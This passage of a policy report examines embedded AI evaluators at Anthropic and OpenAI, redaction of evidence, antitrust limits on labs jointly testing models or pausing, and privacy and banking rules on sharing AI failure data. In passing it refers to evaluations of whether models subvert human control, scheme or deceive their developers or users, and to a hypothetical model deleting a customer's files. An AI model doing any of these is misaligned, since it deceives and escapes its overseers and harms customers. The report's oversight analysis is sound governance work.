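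METR could publish this conclusion but not most of the reasons for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

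A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply on 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). A competitor that wanted to check METR's estimate, or learn from it, would also lack this information. The assessment gave METR a much better view of Anthropic, but everyone else still has to rely on METR's account.

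This may be a bigger problem in AI safety than in accounting. Accountants follow shared rules, so a reader who sees an accountant's signature knows roughly what the accountant checked. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that no comparable rules exist for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and companies' safety claims are usually too imprecise to confirm or disprove. Cotra thinks other researchers need to see the evidence itself for the field to develop good standards.

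Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is more hopeful. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that embedded evaluators try to verify or disprove them. This would make it clearer what the evaluators' conclusions mean, but it wouldn't help outsiders judge the evaluators' reasoning when the developer has redacted the evidence.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements compared

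Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving METR "employee-like" access. It also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison is limited because METR works under an agreement with Anthropic, without the government authority that bank examiners have.

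A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire (an interpretability company) and Transluce (a non-profit research lab). The table compares the main terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with company equipment, office space and internal tools; access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Depends on the project; can include unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and talks with researchers |
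| Scope | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models and safety practices | Alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, with a separate task for each assessor |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information |
| Delay | EconoTimes mentions no power to delay publication | OpenAI can ask for a delay |
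| Veto | None over findings | Assessors write their own conclusions, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

The limits on redaction at Anthropic may be looser than the table suggests. METR says Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November report. METR began that work two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so different terms may have applied.

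OpenAI's four pilots differ considerably. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether models do so in tests or in internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR will set its own priorities within that run.

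Goodfire will use interpretability to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. In the Forum's terms this is mostly supplementation, and Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) thinks it looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's refusal suggests some independence, but it is unusual to choose a neutral intermediary that the client has tried to buy.

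The terms are clearest for Transluce, which will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the reviewers' access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and office space.

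Some of the terms let Transluce push back. It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full report without redactions, so at least one body outside the company's management will see all the evidence, although competitors and the public won't.

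The ban on publishing results about internal-only models keeps some of the most important findings from other labs. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If it found that the model deceived its users, it could tell the committee but not another lab that might be training a similar system. By the time OpenAI released the model, the other lab might have trained one with the same problem.

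In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and considers all four assessors credible, but argues that the pilots fall short of that promise. OpenAI presents the pilots as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, because companies promised less in the accord than Altman did.

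### What staff may tell an assessor

An embedded assessor learns a lot from talking to staff, but it can be unclear what they are allowed to say. Suppose a researcher at Lab A tells an assessor that the lab's monitoring missed several cases of deception and, to explain why, describes how the lab trained the model. The researcher may see this as part of the job, while the lab sees a possible breach of its confidentiality rules, since permission to talk to an evaluator doesn't normally include permission to share everything.

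If the lab punished the researcher, other employees would have a reason to tell evaluators less unless they knew exactly what they were allowed to say. An agreement between a lab and an evaluator does little good if the staff who know about a problem are afraid to mention it.

Apollo Research, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says the pilots' terms bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule guards against mistakes, because an employee may misremember or know only part of the story, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether an employee's statement becomes public evidence. It covers only what Apollo may publish, not what an employee may safely tell it. Mowshowitz notes that former OpenAI safety researchers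 considered the pilots' conditions unacceptable.

### Does this count as joint research?

Some of the embedded work is joint safety research between a lab and an outside organisation. Apollo Research and OpenAI had already worked together to test training methods meant to prevent scheming, and Goodfire's researchers will help OpenAI's staff find faults in training. METR's work at Anthropic is closer to an inspection, in which the company supplies evidence and answers questions while METR reaches its own conclusions.

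Confidentiality contracts with outside evaluators don't connect one lab to another. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it can't simply tell OpenAI how Anthropic fixed a problem. Anthropic said it redacted METR's November report to withhold information that could help other developers, and those developers are the companies that would take part in joint research. An evaluator can use what it learns to design better tests for everyone, as long as the tests don't reveal where the ideas came from. It would need both labs' permission to run one lab's private tests on the other's model or to pass on a training method.

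METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the closest thing so far to a shared assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot exercise on the risks from AI agents they use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, which it had not shown the other three, and to those models' unedited reasoning. Except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing that was important to METR's conclusions.

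Sharing one evaluator would also cut the number of agreements six labs need from 15, one for each pair, to six. But that evaluator would hold secrets from all six labs, and a single break-in or dishonest employee could expose them all. It would also need enough staff to understand six companies' systems. METR's largest assessment of one company took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks.

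## Does competition law forbid labs to cooperate on safety?

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, is meant to stop competitors from making agreements that leave customers with higher prices, worse products or less choice. Most joint safety research has none of these effects and is probably lawful in both the United States and the European Union. An agreement to slow the release of new models is much riskier legally, and discussions about safety can easily turn to release dates. For example, a lab that finds a dangerous fault in a competitor's unreleased model will naturally want to know when the model is due out.

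### The two tests in US law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a federal law from 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would ban most business contracts, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also requires an agreement, so a lab that decides by itself to delay a model doesn't break it, even if the lab hopes others will follow.

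Courts use two main tests to decide whether an agreement is unreasonable. Under the per se rule, they condemn some agreements without considering the reasons for them. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. The Justice Department can prosecute such agreements as crimes, and executives can go to prison for them.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, by weighing their effects on competition. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harmed competition in a particular market, which most plaintiffs fail to do. The defendants can then show that it also helped competition, for example by making a better product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

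*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) shows that the boundary between the two tests isn't always clear. American colleges had agreed to limit the number of football games on television. The Supreme Court said it would ordinarily condemn such a limit outright, but it applied the rule of reason because colleges can't play football against each other without agreeing on some rules. The colleges still lost under that test. Labs could make a similar argument about joint research, since one lab can't test another's model without some agreement.

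The choice of test matters because losing an antitrust case is expensive. A private plaintiff who wins receives treble damages (three times the actual loss) and legal fees. Each defendant can be liable for the whole amount, including damages for harm its partners caused. Customers and state attorneys general can sue even when the federal government approves of the agreement.

### Five kinds of cooperation

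The table ranks five kinds of cooperation by their legal risk in the United States. All five appear in some form in a list by Felstead, a legal researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk. The ranking is a rough judgement because courts have not yet ruled on such arrangements between AI labs.

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods | Low | Labs might agree not to use or develop other methods |
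| Sharing incidents | Low to moderate | Reports could reveal customers or product plans |
| Testing each other's unreleased models | Moderate | Each lab learns what the other is about to sell |
| Setting safety standards | Moderate, or high if the standard excludes competitors | Large labs could write rules that smaller ones can't meet |
| Agreeing to pause | High | Customers wait longer for better models |

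If Lab B gives Lab A a test for deception, both can use it to improve their models, and neither has agreed to compete less. Sharing an incident report is a little riskier because it may also contain commercially sensitive information. A report that a model deleted a customer's files can help other labs prevent the same fault. But if it also names the customer and gives the release date of the next version, a competitor could use it to win the customer or time its own release.

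Testing unreleased models makes this problem harder to avoid. Suppose B learns that A's next model is much better at programming than its own. B might cut its prices or release its next model sooner, which would be good for customers. But if A also learns that B has nothing comparable ready, A might delay its release and charge more. The labs could reduce this risk with a clean team that reports only safety findings to the rest of each company. They could also leave prices, customers and launch dates out of the exchange and state in writing that each will decide independently when to release its models.

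Safety standards can help customers compare products, but companies can also use them to shut out competitors. In 1980 an American fire-safety association considered allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the plan, which lost by four votes. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that a steel manufacturer could be liable to a maker of plastic pipes. A standard requiring every AI developer to run a $50 million test might improve safety, but it would also protect companies that can afford the test from those that can't.

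### Why a pause resembles a limit on output

A pause is an agreement between competitors to stop developing or releasing certain products for a time. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a court could see this as an output restriction, a standard example of an agreement that is illegal per se. Even if the labs agreed to it entirely for safety reasons, the court wouldn't consider those reasons under the per se rule.

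A made-up example shows how a pause might harm customers even if prices stay the same. Suppose 10 million people subscribe to the labs' chatbots, and a new generation of models would be worth an extra $5 a month to each of them. If the labs agree to delay it by three months, the subscribers lose

10 million × $5 × 3 = $150 million.

Treble damages would come to $450 million. Even if the labs put their chance of losing at only 5%, their expected cost would be $22.5 million before legal fees. Subscribers might struggle to prove that the models would have been ready sooner or how much they would have been worth, but the labs would still have to pay lawyers to dispute both points.

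The risk depends on how the labs design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which labs test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it. The other labs learn of the failure and pause work on similar models while researchers investigate. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

In a purely voluntary pause, each lab decides for itself whether to stop, perhaps under public pressure. This raises little antitrust concern because the labs have made no agreement, but it may not achieve much. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking labs to pause training of the most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

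A formal agreement to pause carries the highest legal risk. In an intermediate version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work. This resembles what antitrust lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a go-between. Separate contracts alone wouldn't protect the labs if each signed because it knew the others had promised to stop too.

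Felstead's main point about pauses is that the measures needed to make one effective would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement and what its terms were. A lab will stop only if it expects its competitors to stop, so an effective pause needs firm commitments, notice of failed tests, ways to verify compliance and penalties for cheating.

A promise in OpenAI's charter could raise the same problem. If another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most work) before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI could stop competing on its own without breaking section 1. But Felstead points out that it could hardly assist another company without that company's consent, and the charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. Such an agreement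 could count as an unlawful limit on output, although the promise's conditions are so vague that OpenAI may never have to carry it out.

### Safety as a defence

Labs that avoided the per se rule would still have to show that their agreement helped competition, and the Supreme Court has rejected one common safety argument. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The association argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work.

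The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy. In passing the Act, Congress had already decided that competition generally produces better results, including on quality and safety. Defendants can therefore argue that an agreement promotes competition, but they can't argue that competition itself is harmful.

Joint testing is easier to defend under this rule than a pause. Labs A and B could say that together they found faults neither would have found alone, so both now sell better models, which is an ordinary benefit to competition. To defend a pause, they would probably have to argue that competition was making them release models too early, which is very close to what the engineers argued.

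Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with AI labs because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who didn't hire the engineer, so the labs would have to persuade the court that the scale of the danger matters legally. They could also argue that a limited pause makes it possible to offer a product that customers wouldn't otherwise trust. No lab can be confident that either argument would work.

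### Protection under existing US law

Congress has given joint research some protection through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA). The act dates from 1984, when American companies complained that fear of antitrust suits was holding back their research. It requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement, they are liable only for actual damages. The government then publishes the partners' names and a general description of their work.

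Felstead thinks that well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify, because the act covers theoretical analysis, experiments, the testing of prototypes and the exchange of research information. Labs A and B could use it for joint interpretability research or for tests of each other's models. The act doesn't cover exchanges of information about prices, costs or marketing unless the research reasonably requires them. Since 2004 it has also protected organisations that develop standards, but not the companies that take part in those organisations.

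The NCRPA is least useful for a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict output. If it had applied in the earlier example of a three-month delay, it would have reduced the possible damages from $450 million to $150 million. Felstead proposes that Congress amend it to allow limits on output that are clearly linked to reducing a risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability. The process would have to be transparent, limited in time and open to review.

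The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they share signs of a cyber threat, or ways of defending against it, for cybersecurity purposes. They still may not fix prices, divide up markets or exchange information about future competitive plans. Two labs could probably use the exemption to warn each other that criminals were using a particular jailbreak to write malware. It is much less likely to cover a lab sharing evidence that its model deceives its own developers, or a training method that might prevent this.

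The 2015 act is also temporary. It lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it that November for a few months, then extended it until 30 September 2026. The act protects exchanges after that date only if Congress has renewed it again. Felstead recommends adding an explicit exemption for AI to the act or passing a separate law based on it.

Labs can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. In 2000 the department told an electricity research institute that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange information about cyber threats. In 2014 the department and the FTC said jointly that properly designed exchanges of cyber-threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A similar letter for AI testing would reassure labs, but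 it wouldn't bind courts, customers or state attorneys general. The department also normally publishes the letter and the request, and a lab might not want to reveal its plans for an unreleased model.

Until December 2024, labs could also consult the two agencies' guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These described how the agencies analysed such agreements and set out "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines because they considered the documents out of date. Andrew Ferguson, who later became FTC chair, voted against the withdrawal. By the end of June 2026 the agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance, and several respondents had asked them to protect safety collaboration between AI labs.

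### The rules in Europe

Labs that sell their models in Europe must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. The ban covers agreements that limit production or "technical development", so a joint slowdown would raise obvious concerns. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. An agreement can be exempt if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market.

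The EU also automatically exempts many research agreements under a regulation that took effect in July 2023. Competitors can generally use this exemption if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25%. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI might well exceed that limit together, depending on how regulators define the market. If they did, their agreement could still be lawful, but they would have to assess it themselves under the general rules.

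The exemption also normally requires that all partners have full access to the final results, both for further research and for use in their products, which could be awkward for labs that want to keep secrets. If A and B developed a better training method together, A couldn't withhold it from B and still rely on the exemption. Nor does the exemption cover agreements that limit the partners' freedom to do unrelated research or, with some exceptions, their output or sales.

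European courts have sometimes been more willing than American ones to accept a public-interest reason for restricting competition. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice allowed a Dutch rule that barred lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants, because the rule protected lawyers' independence. In 2023 the court clarified that this reasoning doesn't apply to agreements whose purpose is to restrict competition. Labs that agreed to limit technical progress might therefore be unable to rely on it.

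A case about car emissions shows how technical meetings between competitors can break competition law. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology that cleans diesel exhaust. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the collusion. The companies' technology could clean exhaust better than the law required, but they had met regularly and agreed not to compete on exceeding the legal standard. The Commission didn't object to some of what they had discussed, such as a standard design for the opening through which drivers add the cleaning fluid.

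If AI labs agreed on a common level of safety and also agreed not to exceed it, they would lose a reason to improve. Competition law can therefore help protect safety, as long as customers care enough about safety for companies to compete on it.

### The request for a waiver

In 2026 labs began to ask openly for more freedom to coordinate. The Anthropic Institute, a research group at Anthropic, argued in an essay that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI, and said that Anthropic would expect to do so if it could verify that other leading developers were doing the same. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that in July Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a bill to give AI labs a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about threats.

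On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. He uses "pacing" to mean leaving enough time to make models safe and for outsiders to confirm it, without halting training. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. The essay also called for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

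Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day, agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and making OpenAI's promise about embedded evaluators (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Two days later he said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That same week, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported a separate attempt to create an exemption through the defence bill.

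### The lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, in federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial, and they hope to represent other customers in a class action. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the possible harm to paying subscribers, which is similar to the loss in the earlier example.

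The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They allege that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, the other executives' replies were the acceptance, and Lehane confirmed the deal. They also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. According to Stan, they don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

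Competitors can form an unlawful agreement without a contract or a secret meeting, so the lack of private documents doesn't defeat the case. The Supreme Court held in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) that companies can form one by accepting an invitation to act together, knowing that their competitors have received it too. The plaintiffs can point out that Amodei proposed coordinated limits and that some of the companies invited to join responded with approval.

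However, the companies can fairly reply that Altman was giving an opinion when he said the frontier needs pacing, and that a promise to admit evaluators doesn't limit what OpenAI sells. The known statements don't include an agreed speed, a delayed model or a date. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Lehane's confirmation of joint work helps the plaintiffs only if the work concerned pace as well as safety.

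Labs may also campaign together for legal limits on AI development. Under a doctrine that began with a 1961 railway case, the Sherman Act doesn't punish competitors for asking the government to pass a law, even one that would reduce competition. But the doctrine wouldn't protect a private agreement between labs to slow down while they waited for Congress.

No ruling in *Buist* had become public by early December 2026. The case was filed in September, and a court would not normally have decided so soon whether it could proceed. If the case proceeds, the plaintiffs could demand the companies' internal records about their safety talks, including records the companies would prefer to keep private.

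### Should labs have an exemption?

The argument for clearer protection is that legal uncertainty can stop lawful research. A company's lawyers may advise against an agreement even if they don't think it is illegal, because winning an antitrust case can still take years and cost millions. Much of the benefit of safety research goes to the public and other labs, while the partners bear all the legal risk. Felstead calls this a chilling effect and suggests that fear of regulators may be one reason Anthropic and OpenAI tested only released models in 2025.

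*Buist* gives this argument some support, because the plaintiffs are using both the safety talks and the request for legal permission as evidence. A cautious lab might conclude that it should neither talk to competitors nor ask for permission to do so. But nobody has measured the chilling effect, and the labs have commercial reasons to protect unreleased models whatever the law allows. OpenAI was willing to work with two competitors without an exemption, so the legal risk didn't stop those talks.

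Felstead wants to give the labs only narrow protection from antitrust law, with conditions to stop them from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. Felstead describes the suspicion of agreements between competitors as well founded. The simplest solution would be for Congress to require developers to stop when their models pass certain danger thresholds, because companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring with each other.

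Critics suspect that the labs want an exemption for reasons other than safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a "ruse", but also offer a way to structure safety talks until the US government provides better leadership. There is good reason for this suspicion, because if labs can already do joint safety research under the rule of reason, a broad exemption would mainly let them compete less.

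The labs could benefit financially from a slowdown in at least two ways. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is currently ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on progress could help it keep its lead. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the real reason for a slowdown could be how quickly Anthropic and OpenAI are spending their investors' money. If every lab slowed down, each could spend less on its next model without losing customers to the others.

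Amodei's essay presents coordinated pacing as a way for labs to gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a passage that critics could use against it. The idea makes sense for safety, since a lab that expects to lose its customers won't slow down. But the threat of losing customers is also what keeps companies improving their products, so an agreement that removes it could be a restraint of trade even if the labs' concern for safety is sincere.

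In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of delaying pollution-control technology through an agreement to research it jointly and share it. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. The case is a reason to attach strict conditions to an exemption from competition law, and perhaps to doubt that the conditions would work, but it doesn't show that joint research usually leads to collusion.

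The Trump administration has sided with the critics. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. "Moat-digging" is business slang for building barriers against competitors. That objection applies more strongly to limits that the largest labs could set for everyone than to a rule that lets any developer share evidence of a dangerous fault. The breadth of the request is also in dispute, since Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow waiver.

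The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts about competing firms that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help reduce the present uncertainty. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition, but wanted the agencies to answer requests for guidance promptly. Another thought the labs lacked the right incentives and the government should regulate them directly.

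One of the experts preferred guidance to an exemption partly because agencies can change or withdraw guidance more easily when technology changes. The drawback for labs is that they could start a two-year research project under one set of guidelines and finish it under another. The same expert doubted that agencies could weigh safety against lost competition at all, given the *Professional Engineers* decision. Although the Chamber represents businesses, its experts recommended less than the AI companies had asked for. The Chamber had asked about slowing down, so the answers don't show that the experts consider ordinary joint testing risky.

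Amodei has since put more emphasis on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law in November that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a law would avoid most of the antitrust problem in the way Felstead described. It would also let elected representatives decide how much competition to give up for safety, which answers part of Karpf's objection to an industry that polices itself. Smaller companies could still suffer if large labs had too much influence over the law's details.

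### How much joint research the law prevents

US antitrust law leaves two labs, A and B, considerable room to test each other's unreleased models. They could sign an agreement limited to safety testing, notify the government under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, and give the results to a clean team that has no role in commercial decisions. Each lab would remain free to release its model whatever the other found. If B discovered that A's model could help someone make a biological weapon, it could tell A and, depending on their agreement, the government. A could then decide on its own to delay the model.

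The difficult cases arise when the research itself seems to require a delay. B might need A to keep its model off the market for 20 business days so that a pre-release test can finish before the release. Courts apply the rule of reason to a restriction that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project, and they can accept it. A short delay for one model, with a fixed end date, would have a fair chance. A would be safer still if it set its own testing period and invited B to use it. A promise by both labs to release nothing until they were jointly satisfied would look much more like a pause.

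The law is therefore a fairly weak explanation for the lack of joint research on model internals or training methods. Labs A and B could study a probe together without agreeing on when to sell anything, and the NCRPA was written for research of this kind. They would still have legal costs, and a private plaintiff might try to present their meetings as part of a wider agreement. A favourable business review letter or new federal guidelines could reduce that risk without an act of Congress, but neither would solve the dual confidentiality problem.

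## Which other laws keep labs and regulated firms from pooling data and findings?

Privacy law often stops a hospital from showing a lab how the lab's model failed, while competition law rarely does, because hospitals and labs don't compete. Hospital group C has to protect the privacy of the patients who appear in its records of AI failures. A bank has to protect its customers' data and keep its supervisors' criticisms confidential. Labs, hospitals and banks all worry about lawsuits too, since a written safety finding can become evidence against whoever wrote or received it.

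### Sending patients' records to a lab

In the EU, C must follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information about an identifiable person. To send its incident records to Lab A, C needs a lawful basis under Article 6, such as the patient's consent. Health data has extra protection, so C also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9, such as explicit consent or scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law and suitable safeguards. C must also inform patients of who will receive their data, and send no more than the work requires. If A is outside the EU, C needs a legal route for the transfer, such as contract terms approved by the European Commission. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

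If A studies the records only on C's instructions, it is a "processor", and C stays responsible for deciding how A uses them. If A decides to use them to improve the model it sells to everyone, it becomes a "controller" and needs its own legal justification. Under the GDPR's preamble, scientific research should be interpreted broadly and includes privately funded work, so a joint study of dosing errors might qualify, though routine product development is less likely to.

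In the United States, C must follow the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). A hospital may use records without patients' permission for treatment, payment and its own operations, which include improving the quality of care. C could therefore hire A as a "business associate" to find out why the model failed in C's clinics. Their contract would have to limit A to that job, which would usually rule out using the records to improve A's product for other customers. To share records for research, C would generally need either each patient's written authorisation or a waiver from a review board. Without either, it could still send a "limited data set", which leaves out names and street addresses but can keep dates and postcodes, if A signs an agreement on its use.

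HIPAA applies to hospitals, insurers and the companies that work for them. It protects a transcript from C's clinical assistant but generally not a conversation in which someone describes the same illness to an ordinary chatbot, while the GDPR covers both.

### Why removing names is often not enough

HIPAA no longer applies to a record once a hospital has properly de-identified it. One way to do this is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, exact dates and most geographic detail, as long as the hospital doesn't know of a way to identify the patient from the rest. The other is to have a qualified expert certify that the risk of identification is very small.

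A record without a name may still describe only one person. If a population has N people and a share f of them has each listed trait, the expected number of people who match is

N × f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × …,

assuming the traits are independent. Take a city of 1 million people and a record that gives a patient's age in years (shared by about 1 in 80), sex (1 in 2), postal district (1 in 20) and a condition that affects 1 in 1,000. The expected number of matches is 0.3, so the patient is probably the only one. Anyone who knows a neighbour with that condition could recognise the record and learn everything else in it.

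In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, showed that people can be identified from medical records even when their names have been removed. Massachusetts had released state employees' hospital records without names. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, matched it to the records by birth date, sex and postcode, and found the governor's records.

The GDPR is stricter than HIPAA about what counts as anonymous. If C replaces names with codes and keeps the key, the records are still personal data for C. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, that coded data might not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. But the court held that the organisation that collected the data must still disclose the recipients to the people the data is about. A frontier lab with large collections of web text and strong search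 tools might also struggle to show that it couldn't identify a patient.

Transcripts are harder to clean than tables because identifying details can appear anywhere in the text. C could change the patient's age, town and admission date and run the model again. If the assistant still suggests the wrong dose, C can send A the altered transcript. If the error disappears, C has learned something about its cause but has no transcript that is safe to send and still shows the error.

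European hospitals will have another way to share data under the European Health Data Space regulation. Researchers and companies will be able to apply for permits to use health data for purposes including training and testing AI. They will work in a secure environment and take out only anonymous results. Most of these rules don't apply until March 2029.

### What a bank can't tell a lab

Suppose a bank, E, uses Lab A's model to look for money laundering. To understand the model's mistakes, A would find it most useful to see the cases the model missed and the cases in which E's staff confirmed its suspicions. But when an American bank suspects laundering, it files a suspicious activity report with the government, and federal law, with few exceptions, forbids it to reveal that the report exists. E could give A overall error rates, but it would have to leave out many of the cases that explain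 them.

E also has to protect confidential supervisory information, which includes examiners' reports and ratings. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, this information belongs to the Federal Reserve even when E holds a copy. E can show it to certain people who need it for their work for the bank, such as its lawyers and auditors, but needs permission to show it to anyone else. The rules don't cover documents that E wrote for its own business, unless they repeat what the examiners found. E could therefore tell A that the model had wrongly blocked 400 payments, but not that examiners had criticised E's controls over it. If examiners criticised five banks for the same fault in the same model, the banks couldn't freely discuss the criticism with each other, and only the supervisor would know that all five had received it.

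Banks also have to manage the risk of models they can't inspect. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. The agencies accept that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but still expect a bank to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, and to keep checking its results. A bank could use this expectation to press a vendor for joint testing.

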